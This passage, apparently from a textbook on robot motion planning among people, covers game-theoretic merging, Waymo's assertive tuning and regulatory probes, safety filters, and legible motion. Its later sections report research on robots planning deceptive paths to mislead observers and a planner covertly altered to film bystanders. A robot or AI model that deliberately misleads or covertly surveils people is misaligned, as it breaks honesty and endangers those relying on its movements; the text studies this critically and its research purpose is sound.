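Suppose a driver prefers 15 m/s but also dislikes going faster or slower than the car in front. If the reward for driving at speed v behind a car at speed c is −(v − 15)² − 3(v − c)², the driver's best speed is (15 + 3c)/4. An automated car that merges in front at 11 m/s slows the driver to 12 m/s, and each further 1 m/s reduction in its speed slows the driver by another 0.75 m/s. The planner needs this slope for whole trajectories, and calculates it by *implicit differentiation*. The gradient of R_H is zero at the driver's best response, so the planner works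 out how that response must shift to keep the gradient at zero when the robot's plan changes slightly. This is fast enough for the planner to replan in near real time.

The model leaves out drivers who try to influence the robot in return, so the planner does not predict that a driver might speed up to close the gap and deter the merge.

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) used this method to control a simulated car. A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles would merge behind them, and the researchers call the resulting behaviour defensive and opaque. Their car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming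 them as signals.

The researchers also tested the method with human drivers, and their results suggest the car could bring about the reactions it planned for. This supports the model of how drivers usually respond, but it is much weaker evidence about the occasional driver who does not respond, and the danger of cutting in depends mostly on that driver. Sadigh warns in her thesis that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data, and examines how errors in the learned reward would affect safety.

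### When going first pays

A numerical example shows the hazard. The hospital robot and a person reach a corridor crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. The delays below are illustrative and in seconds, with the robot's first and the person's second.

| | Person yields | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 0 / 3 | 60 / 3,000 |
| Robot yields | 6 / 6 | 4 / 0 |

If both go, they collide. The robot loses a minute while staff check and restart it, and the 3,000 seconds stand for the person's injury. If both yield, they lose time working out who should move.

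This game has two Nash equilibria. Either the robot goes and the person yields, or the person goes and the robot yields. As the leader, the robot can choose between them. If it goes, the person yields, because yielding costs the person 3 and going costs 3,000. If it yields, the person goes. Going first costs the robot 0 and yielding costs it 4, so it always goes first.

Raising the person's penalty for a collision from 3,000 to 30,000 would make the model predict even more confidently that they will get out of the way. Even with the original penalty and a very low β of 0.01 per second, the noisily rational model from the previous section puts the odds that the person yields at about ten trillion to one. People mostly walk in front of robots because they have not noticed them, and a model of preferences does not represent that.

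So let p be the probability that the person yields when the robot goes, and assume that the person always goes when the robot yields. Counting only its own costs, the robot should go first if

60 · (1 − p) < 4

which means p must be above 93.3%. Suppose one person in twenty has not noticed the robot, so that p is 95%. Going first then costs the robot 3 seconds on average, and yielding costs it 4. The robot goes, and saves an average of one second. The person's average cost rises from 0 to 153. At 200 such crossings a day, the robot would hit ten people.

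Now let the planner add the person's costs, multiplied by a weight w:

60 · (1 − p) + w · [ 3p + 3,000 · (1 − p) ] < 4

| Weight on the person's costs | Yielding must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.97% |

Even if the planner gives the person's injury a weight of only one hundredth, the robot waits when p is 95%. At full weight, going first is the better choice only if fewer than one person in about 3,000 fails to yield. No robot could verify that from a few hundred encounters, so in practice a planner that counts the person's injury properly should not rely on the person yielding.

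*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) applies a similar change to driving. It observes that game-theoretic planners are making automated cars more aggressive, and adds to the car's objective the extra cost that its behaviour imposes on the other driver. The paper also reports that such a term helps explain recorded human driving, so a courteous car may be closer to what other drivers already expect. The planner in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) has an adjustable "selfishness factor" that, much like w, controls how much the car considers the human driver's reward.

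Courtesy terms still depend on the estimate of p, and a planner that learns from its own encounters can corrupt that estimate. When the robot goes first and someone brakes hard, the log counts that person as having yielded. An engineer who fits a new model to these logs will find that people are very accommodating, and the new planner will go first more often. A near miss and a relaxed wave-through look the same in this data unless the log also includes how hard the person had to brake. Drivers may also stop leaving gaps after several automated cars have cut in front of them, and the old estimate of p will then be too high when the planner relies on it most.

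### Keeping a way out until the answer is known

The robot at the crossing does not have to decide at once. In *contingency planning*, it prepares one plan for the case in which the person yields and another for the case in which they do not. The two plans must begin with the same actions, because the robot cannot yet tell which case it is in. It minimises

cost of the shared part + p · cost if the person yields + (1 − p) · cost if not

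and both complete plans must avoid a collision. The estimate of p now affects only how efficient the robot is. If it is wrong, the robot loses time.

Suppose the robot is 2 m from the crossing. With the braking figures used earlier, it needs 0.48 m to stop from 0.8 m/s, so it can drive at full speed for 1.9 s before it has to brake or commit to crossing. If the person has clearly slowed down by then, the robot has lost no time by keeping the option to stop. If it needs longer to tell whether the person is slowing down, it has to approach more slowly.

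| Response clear after | Approach speed | Delay if the person yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 0.80 m/s | none |
| 2.5 s | 0.66 m/s | 0.45 s |
| 3.2 s | 0.54 m/s | 1.1 s |
| 11.2 s | 0.17 m/s | 9 s |

In the 2.5-second case, a robot using contingency planning loses 0.45 s if the person yields and about 4.45 s if it has to stop. With p at 95%, the average loss is 0.65 s, which is less than for going first (3 s) or yielding (4 s), even if the robot counts only its own losses. A person who sees the robot slow down may take that as an invitation to go, which lowers p, but contingency planning is still better than yielding as long as p is above about 11%.

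The last two rows use the times from the previous section that Bansal and colleagues calculated for recognising a type of walker. Recognising whether someone is yielding is a different problem, but it could take as long with a person who dawdles. If recognition took 11.2 s, the robot would do better to stop and let the person go first.

A robot can also act to learn sooner how a person will react. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reward a car for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver as well as for making progress. At an intersection, this car inches forward to test whether it can go through. They report that such probing estimates a driver's style or attention significantly better than watching passively. The probe is safe as long as the car can still stop short of the other driver's path. Once its nose is in that path,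 the other driver has to brake.

Contingency planning also assumes that stopping is safe and that the person's response is final. Someone who slows down to read a message and then walks on has unintentionally given a clear signal. Once the robot passes its last stopping point, it has no protection against this.

### Robotaxis tuned to be assertive

Robotaxis face this choice thousands of times a day, and Waymo has deliberately made its cars less hesitant. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the Alphabet-owned company, says Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

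The reason is fair, and the example above understates it, because a car that yields also delays everyone behind it. If five cars are waiting behind it and each loses 4 s, yielding causes 24 s of delay in total instead of 4. A planner that ignores the injury would then go first whenever p exceeds 60%. But if the planner gives the person's losses full weight, the threshold only falls from 99.97% to 99.3%, and being hit by a car is far worse than being hit by a slow hospital robot. Traffic flow is therefore a good reason for a car to move off promptly when it has priority or the other person has clearly yielded, but it hardly changes the case for going first on the chance that someone will yield.

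People have described more than prompt starts. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner, and that witnesses have seen illegal U-turns and rolling stops. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had got past the front of it. The car's plan may well have been safe, since he was already out of its way, but he was still startled. These individual sightings do not show how often such things happen.

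Regulators have mostly looked at other behaviour. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes by December. Waymo issued a recall to correct its software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA later opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

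The published accounts do not link these violations to the assertive tuning, and one points to a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board about an incident in Austin that January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

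In Santa Monica the same month, a child ran into the road near a school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children nearby, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. A planner that estimates how people will react cannot count on a child to react to a car she has not seen, so near a school it has to set its speed for the worst case.

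Waymo's overall safety record is better than the anecdotes suggest. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars generated 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles, but notes that the service has a short history and operates mainly in cities. The figure does not isolate the effect of the assertive software. Claims data would also miss much of the harm such driving could cause, because a pedestrian who jumps back from an accelerating car, or a driver who brakes hard to let one merge, usually has nothing to claim for.

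## Safety filters that can override the mission

When one planner handles both the delivery and the avoidance of people, a single bad estimate of how people behave can make the robot fail at both. A *safety filter* separates the two jobs. The planner, which the literature on filters calls the *task policy*, proposes an action, and the filter checks it before the motors receive it. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) see reuse as the main benefit, because engineers can give a robot a new task without building safety into the new policy.

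### From proposal to action

The filter relies on the value V from the safety game described earlier, which is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot does its best and the other agent does its worst. To check an action u in state x, the filter computes

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

where g is the present margin, d is the other agent's action and f gives the next state. If Q is zero or more, the robot can take u and still avoid failure afterwards, whatever the other agent does. Each control cycle then runs as follows:

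1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter computes Q for that action against the worst reply.
3. If Q is high enough, the action goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If Q is too low, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes, or hands control to a *fallback policy* whose only aim is to keep the robot safe.

In the earlier game on a line of cells, V equals the gap at speed 1 and the gap minus 3 at speed 2, and the person can come two cells closer each turn. Suppose the robot is eight cells away at speed 2, and its task policy always proposes full speed. Keeping that speed leaves a gap of four cells at worst, which gives a V of 1, so the filter allows it. One more turn at full speed would leave no gap and a V of −3, so the filter slows the robot to speed 1, then stops it on the next turn, just as the person reaches it.

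This is a *last-resort* filter, which leaves the task policy alone until the last moment the robot can still avoid failure. It has to check the proposed action as well as the present state. At speed 2 with a gap of four, V is still positive, so a check on the state alone would let the robot drive into a position where it can no longer avoid failure. The last-resort rule printed in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) checks only the state. At the paper's rate of 30 checks a second, the difference is probably small, but it grows with the time between checks.

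### Perfect filters and gentle ones

A *perfect filter* passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it, whatever the other agent does. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a perfect filter exists for any well-defined *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the robot has to work safely. These conditions include how hard someone may push the robot and which states count as failures. The filter would be perfect only within those conditions, and for most practical robots, nobody can compute it.

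The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the same situation, one perfect filter might let the robot approach the wall slowly, while another might brake as hard as it can.

Filters based on a *control barrier function* intervene earlier. Such a function, h, is negative in every failure state, and wherever h is zero or more the robot has some action for which

h(next state) ≥ γ · h(present state)

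with γ between 0 and 1. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. At γ = 0.9, the margin can shrink by at most 10% per step, so at least 35% of it remains after ten steps and it never becomes negative.

Oh and colleagues prove that V can serve as h, which turns the condition into Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x). In the cell game, the robot at speed 2 and eight cells away has a V of 5, so with γ = 0.5 an action needs a Q of at least 2.5. Keeping full speed has a Q of only 1. The filter therefore slows the robot one turn earlier than the last-resort filter, and if the person keeps coming, the robot stops with three cells to spare instead of none.

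This gentler filter is imperfect because it prevented full speed at eight cells, where full speed was safe. A designer has to choose between intervening in the mission as late as possible and giving people some warning. In a hospital corridor, the warning seems well worth a little lost time.

### Where the safety value comes from

A walking robot needs 30 to 50 state variables, according to Nguyen and colleagues, which is far too many to compute V on a grid. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) avoid this problem by using a simpler model that describes a four-legged Unitree Go1 by its position and heading. They treat the difference between this model and the real robot as a disturbance chosen by an adversary. A neural network then estimates the safety value from a laser scan of the surroundings.

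The filter was tested with a planner that headed straight for the goal and ignored obstacles. Without the filter, the robot collided in all ten trials. With it, nine trials succeeded and one ran out of time. On a floor made slippery with oil, eight succeeded and two ended in collisions.

Engineers have traditionally written the control barrier function h by hand for each robot, using its equations of motion. There is no general method for doing this, and the safe set defined by a poorly chosen h includes only a small part of the states that are safe, so the filter intervenes more than it needs to.

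To build a safety filter, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fernández Fisac, 2023) trains a fallback policy and an adversary together in simulation. The adversary is rewarded for making the robot fail, for example by pushing it. Another network, the *critic*, learns to estimate Q.

Such training can cycle without settling. The fallback learns to dodge left, the adversary learns to cover the left, the fallback switches to the right, and so on. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, let the adversary learn faster than the fallback, so that its attacks stay close to the best reply to the fallback's current policy, and update the critic in a way that anticipates how both will respond. They prove that training then converges locally, meaning that it settles if it starts close enough to a suitable pair of policies. The proof covers only training, so the resulting robot may still be unsafe. For example,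 the adversary could settle on charging head-on without ever trying to cut in from the side, which would leave the fallback unprepared for that attack.

The *gameplay filter* of Nguyen and colleagues reuses the trained adversary while the robot is working. Before allowing an action, the filter simulates a short match in which the robot takes that action and then follows its fallback, with the adversary attacking throughout. It allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing. One match is enough if the adversary is the worst possible, because a strategy that beats the worst adversary beats all the others.

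During training, the adversary could push a simulated four-legged robot with a force of up to 50 N. The researchers then tugged at the real robot as it walked. With the gameplay filter, it stayed on its feet in seven of ten runs, compared with four when it relied on the critic alone and none without a filter. In the three runs that failed with the gameplay filter, the tugs peaked above 50 N. On irregular ground, which the training had not covered, the robot completed all ten runs with the gameplay filter and five without a filter.

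On irregular ground, successful runs took 41 s on average with the filter and 16 s without it. The paper says that the filter does not make the task impractical, but that delay would matter a good deal for a delivery. The experiments also counted only falls as failures, and one way the robot stays upright is by springing into a wide stance, which could kick someone standing beside it.

### Training the task policy inside the filter

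Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Turning Safety into Competence* that training the task policy with the safety filter already in place can keep the filter from making the robot too cautious, a common worry among engineers. They test their method, Safety to Competence, on a touchdown game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. The first robot to reach the other's line wins. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once.

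The researchers first use MAGICS to train a fallback, an adversary and a critic, without any reward for touchdowns. They then build the filter into the simulator and train the task policies by having them play each other. Whenever a policy proposes an unsafe action, the simulator carries out the filter's correction instead, and the policy learns from the result. To keep a policy from adapting too closely to its latest rival, the researchers let the opponent come from a pool of earlier versions in 35% of the simulated games, favoring those that win about half the time. The robot uses the same filter outside the simulator.

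A policy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, compared with ideal play, against the opponent best able to take advantage of it. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters and start from safe states, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game, as long as both keep to safe policies.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so the player could switch to the same policy in the filtered game and gain just as much. Then the players were not at an equilibrium of the filtered game, which contradicts the starting assumption.

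The theorem's assumptions exclude much of what a robot may meet in public. It does not cover an opponent who takes risks, such as one who sprints along the edge of the field and could be forced out but usually isn't. It also does not cover imperfect filters, and the learned filter is imperfect, since some violations occurred from safe starts. The learned filter also uses the barrier condition, which blocks some safe actions unless γ is zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for imperfect filters remains an open problem.

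They compared their method with four others that teach safety and the task together. One ends a training game at any violation, another subtracts a penalty, and two try to keep the average number of violations within a set limit. They also tested each of the four with the filter added after training. The table shows percentages of games for the symmetric game and for a version where one robot attacks and the other defends. Arrows show the change when the filter was added.

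| Training method | Wins, symmetric | Safe, symmetric | Wins, attack–defence | Safe, attack–defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| End game at violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Budget (constrained updates) | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
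| Budget (adaptive penalty) | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to correct.

The paper's discussion leaves out the attack–defence results, which support the same point more strongly. In those results, the late filter cut the win rate of the best alternative by 22 points without making it any safer. Anyone who plans to add a filter to an existing delivery robot should expect some loss of performance and, if possible, retrain the planner with the filter.

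The strongest opponent in the test pool beat Safety to Competence by a net 0.11 of games, or roughly 55 wins to 45. The figure for the other methods was between 0.54 and 0.75. The pool included reckless opponents without filters, which is reassuring given the limits of the theorem. But it included no opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy, so 0.11 probably underestimates how exploitable the policy is. A thief who could study a robot for weeks would be closer to such an opponent.

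The rule for assigning blame would also cause trouble in a corridor. When two players collide, the one moving faster toward the other is at fault and loses, so a robot could win by cutting in front of someone and stopping so that they walk into it. The filter works against this tactic because its margin includes the distance to the opponent. Even so, a designer should not reward a robot among the public for collisions that are somebody else's fault.

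### Twenty rounds against a person

Wu and colleagues then had a real Go2 play the attack–defence game against a human opponent, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, the robot reached the line in 70% of rounds and stayed safe in 80%. As defender, it held out until time ran out in 70% and stayed safe in 90%.

The violations in these figures include falls and leaving the field as well as collisions. The paper does not break them down, so the figures do not show how often the robot hit its opponent. Ten rounds are also too few to estimate how often rare events happen. With 2 failures in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The best alternative method failed in 4 of 10 attacking rounds, but the sample is too small to show that it fails more often.

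As a defender, a policy trained with one of the violation budgets had no violations but never stopped the attacker. It walked across the field without contesting anything, much as a robot can stay safe in a crowd by freezing. The researchers did not try the other methods with the filter on the real robot, so the results of these rounds don't distinguish the effect of the filter from the effect of training with it.

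The human's peak speed averaged 2.1 m/s when the robot attacked and 2.4 m/s when it defended, both above the 2 m/s limit in the corridor example. Hospital staff sometimes run, so a filter built for a hospital would need a higher limit.

### Filters that keep the mission possible

A filter that only avoids failure may also prevent a robot from ever finishing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen, et al., 2026) illustrates this with a Go2 robot that has to jump a 25 cm gap but whose task policy just walks in the right direction. In simulation, a filter that only avoided falls got the robot safely across in 0.7% of attempts.

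A *reach–avoid* filter also requires that the robot can still reach its target safely. With this filter, the robot got across far more often, but it frequently fell on landing because the filter required nothing after the robot reached the target. The new filter is for *strict reach–avoid–stay* tasks, in which the robot must reach the target without failing and then stay there safely from then on.

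The researchers build the filter by solving two games in sequence. The first identifies the part of the target where the robot can remain safely whatever the disturbance. In the jumping task, this excludes landings so fast or so tilted that the robot is bound to fall. The second identifies the states from which the robot can reach that part without failing or entering the rest of the target on the way. The filter uses the value from the second game until the robot arrives, then switches to the value from the first.

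The table compares the filters over 1,000 simulated jumps and 1,000 simulated races between small cars.

| Filter | Jumps without a fall | Jumps across, safe afterwards | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 85.6% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Reach–avoid | 63.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.6 |
| Reach–avoid–stay | 86.9% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.6 |

The new filter was about as safe as the cautious one and let the robot do its job, though about one simulated jump in eight still failed. The researchers also show a real Go2 making the jump, but report no success rate for it. They note that their proofs do not automatically extend to learned values.

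Even with exact values, the filter guarantees only that success remains possible, so a task policy that kept the robot on the near side of the gap forever would satisfy the filter.

Missions that depend on people are harder to protect this way. As with the blocked loading area, the filter has nothing to preserve unless the designer assumes that people eventually move on. With that assumption, the filter might push the robot forward when it would be polite to wait, because waiting puts the delivery at risk. In shared spaces, the mission filter should probably be limited to actions that an ordinary avoid-only filter allows.

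### Hazards outside the filter

A filter protects only against what its safety margin measures. The margin in the touchdown game covers falls, the edge of the field and the distance to the opponent. The same filter wouldn't stop a hospital robot from running into an infusion line trailing across the floor, or from blocking a patient's way to the toilet while keeping a safe distance. Distance alone also doesn't show how hard the robot bumps into someone. Designers can add such hazards to the margin, but only if they think of them in advance.

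The filter also requires the position of everyone nearby. In the trials against a person, both the robot and the human wore trackers, but visitors do not. Nguyen and colleagues assume an accurate estimate of the robot's state, and suggest that a larger failure set can compensate for moderate errors. In the corridor example, a 0.3 m error in locating a person moving at 2 m/s would raise the required gap from 2.48 m to 2.78 m.

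A larger failure set doesn't help with people the robot can't see. If someone could run out at 2 m/s from behind a corner 1 m ahead, the hospital robot would have to approach at no more than 0.26 m/s to stop in time. A filter that accounts only for detected people would let the robot pass the corner at full speed.

Lin and colleagues had to make their filter less conservative for it to work well in narrow corridors. They discarded all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, which would exclude anyone stepping out of a side door. They also switched off a calibration step that corrects for learning errors. In their simulations with the planner that ignored obstacles, that step had cut collisions from 55% to 8% of trials. The researchers suggest that the filter was too conservative in tight spaces because it is designed for worst-case disturbances and because its training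 included no walls.

Learned simulators may also predict nonsense in situations unlike their training data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a filter against an adversary in such a simulator and ends each simulated run once it leaves the situations the data cover. This keeps the filter from learning from nonsensical predictions, but it still gets no experience of the situations missing from the data.

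Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose a person steps out 1 m in front of the hospital robot and walks toward it at 1.2 m/s while it is moving at 0.8 m/s. The robot needs a gap of 1.68 m to stop before contact, so even with immediate braking it is still moving at about 0.47 m/s when they meet. A filter that searches for the closest safe action will find none, so the software must specify what to do instead. Wu and colleagues switch to the fallback policy. That is sensible, but a fallback trained to keep the robot from falling may not minimize harm to the person.

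### Overrides that people notice

A last-resort filter may bother people even when it works, because it takes over suddenly. Oh and colleagues tested how drivers experience this in *Safety with Agency*, the only one of these studies to measure how people felt about being overridden.

In one experiment, 83 people drove a simulated racing car. Of these, 29 had a last-resort filter, 29 had a filter with the barrier condition, and 25 drove without help. Both filters used the same learned safety value, so they differed only in how they intervened.

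The smoother filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the smoother filter's average correction was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the researchers' scale. If those averages cover only the moments of intervention, both filters changed the driving by about the same total amount, and the smoother one spread its changes over more time. Drivers with the smoother filter felt more in control and found the drive less jerky. They also had slightly fewer accidents, though this difference was not statistically significant. People rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than driving with no filter.

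Frequent small corrections bothered the drivers in the study less than rare large ones, which supports slowing a robot early. The study is limited as evidence about corridors, though, because the drivers wanted to go fast and were steering themselves, while a visitor has no control over the robot and may never have seen one before.

The researchers also chose not to treat the opposing car as an adversary. A car alongside can always cause a crash by swerving, so a filter that guarded against this would have prevented all overtaking. A delivery robot can guard against the worst case and still get past by slowing down, as in the corridor example.

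Drivers in the study also saw arrows on the screen showing the direction and size of each correction. A visitor in a corridor gets no such display and has to work out from the robot's movement what it is about to do.

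## Readable motion for people, concealed motion from adversaries

A robot's path affects how much an observer can tell about where it is going. Suppose a robot crosses a hospital lobby toward two doors that are close together. The nurse who sent it knows which door it will use and expects it to go straight there. A visitor who doesn't know may need to see the robot turn clearly toward one door before deciding where to walk.

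### Predictable and legible paths

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined a separate kind of readable motion for each of these observers. Predictable motion suits the nurse and legible motion suits the visitor:

predictable path = the path that maximises P(path | goal)

legible path = the path that maximises P(goal | path so far), as early as possible

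Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(goal | path so far) = P(path so far | goal) · P(goal) / [ sum of the same product over all candidate goals ]

The numerator is larger when the path is likely for the robot's own goal, so predictable motion is often fairly legible too. But the denominator includes the other goals, so the robot can also become more legible by taking a path that is less likely for those goals, even if it has to leave the path that the nurse expects.

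To put numbers on this, the planner needs a model of the observer. The usual one assumes that people expect efficient movement:

P(path so far | goal) ∝ exp[ −(cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start) ]

Suppose the two doors are 2 m apart in a wall 6 m ahead, and the robot starts midway between them. Its goal is the right-hand door, and each metre of path adds a penalty of 5 units. The table compares four paths. The last three columns give the probability that an observer assigns to the right-hand door once the robot is 1, 3 and 5 m nearer the wall.

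| Path | Length | Likelihood relative to straight line | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 6.08 m | 1 | 58% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Swings 1.5 m to the right by halfway | 6.40 m | 0.21 | 73% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Keeps to the centre line for 5 m | 6.41 m | 0.19 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swings 1.5 m to the left by halfway | 7.26 m | 0.003 | 27% | 1% | 76% |

Swinging to the right adds 32 cm to the path and makes the visitor almost certain of the robot's goal by halfway. To the nurse, that path is only about a fifth as likely as the straight one, about as odd as staying on the centre line, which hides the goal.

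Dragan and colleagues report experiments confirming that predictability and legibility can conflict. Exaggeration also helps only up to a limit. In the formula, swinging 3 m to the right works even better than 1.5 m, but a real visitor would start to wonder whether the robot was going somewhere else or had a fault. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the path can depart from the expected one. In its studies with novice users, legibility improved within this limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

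In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested readable motion in a physical collaboration task, and the results suggest that it improved performance as well as people's trust and comfort. A visitor crossing a lobby, by contrast, shares no task with the robot and may glance at it only once.

People may also see the robot from a bad angle. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa write in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier algorithms assumed an observer who sees the robot's whole configuration at all times. Someone standing at the side wall of the lobby can easily see how far the robot has advanced, but its swing to the right is hard to judge because it happens along their line of sight.

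Researchers have extended legible planning to corridors, where the useful "goal" for a person to infer is the side on which the robot will pass. But even a perfectly legible destination doesn't reveal everything a robot is doing. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) changed a simulated planner's cost function so that the robot's camera would capture more of the people nearby. The robot still did its job, sometimes with only a small change in path length.

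### Why contests reward concealment

Readable behaviour can make a guard robot much less effective. Suppose a robot guards two doors, spending each minute at one of them, and a break-in takes one minute. If the robot alternates, an intruder can time the break-in to avoid it, as with a fixed fence patrol, and is never caught. If it picks a door at random each minute, with equal probability, and the intruder must commit before seeing the choice, it has a one-half chance of catching a single attempt. No other rule does better against an intruder who knows it, because favouring one door leaves the other less guarded.

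Randomness makes the robot worse at ordinary monitoring. A guard that alternates between two doors never leaves either unchecked for more than a minute, while one that chooses randomly has a 1/8 chance of leaving a given door unchecked for any particular three minutes. But randomness also lets robots bluff, according to *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments*. If an intruder can see only one stretch of a perimeter, the robots can move so that they appear more numerous than they are.

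The same incentive applies to single movements. The attacking robot in the touchdown game does worse if the defender can tell early which side it will take. In the lobby, a thief waiting between the doors wants the robot to swing to the right, and the robot's best reply is one of the last two paths in the table.

### Motion that misleads people

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) ran seven user studies of such paths. They began by asking six people and a professional animator to draw misleading routes for a disc on a screen. In about two thirds of cases, the six exaggerated a movement toward the wrong goal, like the swing to the left in the table. A few kept the goal ambiguous, and others switched back and forth between the two goals.

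The researchers reproduced these strategies by changing what the planner optimises. For the first strategy, the planner minimises the probability of the true goal along the whole path. When 313 online participants watched parts of the motion, this strategy misled them most, followed by the ambiguous path. The method also worked on a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles.

To see how people react to being misled, the researchers had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds, then misled them in the third. Afterwards, people rated it as a better opponent but trusted it less. Some commented that it had followed the rules, but that they now knew it could trick them. The paper's discussion adds that deception made people rate the robot as more intelligent and engaging, but the increase in intelligence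 ratings was not statistically significant, and the increase in engagement ratings was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Five of the 12 thought the deception was unintentional, and three of those attributed it to how the arm had to move. This matters for safety because a visitor who mistakes a feint for a mechanical quirk has no reason to doubt the robot's next movement.

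When there are only two goals, a robot that always lies soon stops fooling people, because they learn to expect the other goal. The final study treated this as a zero-sum game in which the robot tells the truth or lies and the person believes it or doesn't. If the robot lies more than half the time, the person does better by always disbelieving it, and if it lies less than half, by always believing it. The robot's best strategy is therefore to lie at random half the time, just as the guard's is to split its time evenly between the doors.

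The researchers tested this over six rounds with 51 online participants. One robot always exaggerated its motion toward the wrong goal, another always moved ambiguously, and a third lied in the first round and mixed truth and lies after that. The first and third fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous one fooled about 40%. Over all six rounds, the third robot fooled people most often, partly because it happened to lie in four of them. Someone who always believed it would have been wrong 67% of the time, compared with 50% if it had lied in half the rounds.

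These experiments had no one standing in the robot's way, but misleading motion could be hazardous around people. A visitor who saw the robot swing left in the lobby would be 99% sure by the halfway point that it was going to the left-hand door. They might politely step to the right, into its actual path. In the drawing study, most of those who commented on timing wanted the robot to speed up at the end of a misleading path, so that it reached the goal before anyone caught on. Speeding up then could make the hazard worse and would probably startle people.

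Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot able to plan deception can use the same calculation to tell when it is deceiving people by accident. For example, if a delivery robot swings left around a parked trolley before turning right, its software could detect that the path suggests the wrong door and choose another way around.

### Friendly and hostile observers together

A nurse and a thief may watch the same robot at the same time. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) first handled one kind of observer at a time. They assumed that an observer gets only partial information about each action and lists the goals that fit that information. A *k-ambiguous* plan leaves at least k goals possible at the end, and a *j-legible* plan leaves at most j. For instance, a robot building a chair rather than a table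 can reveal this early by picking up the seat before the legs.

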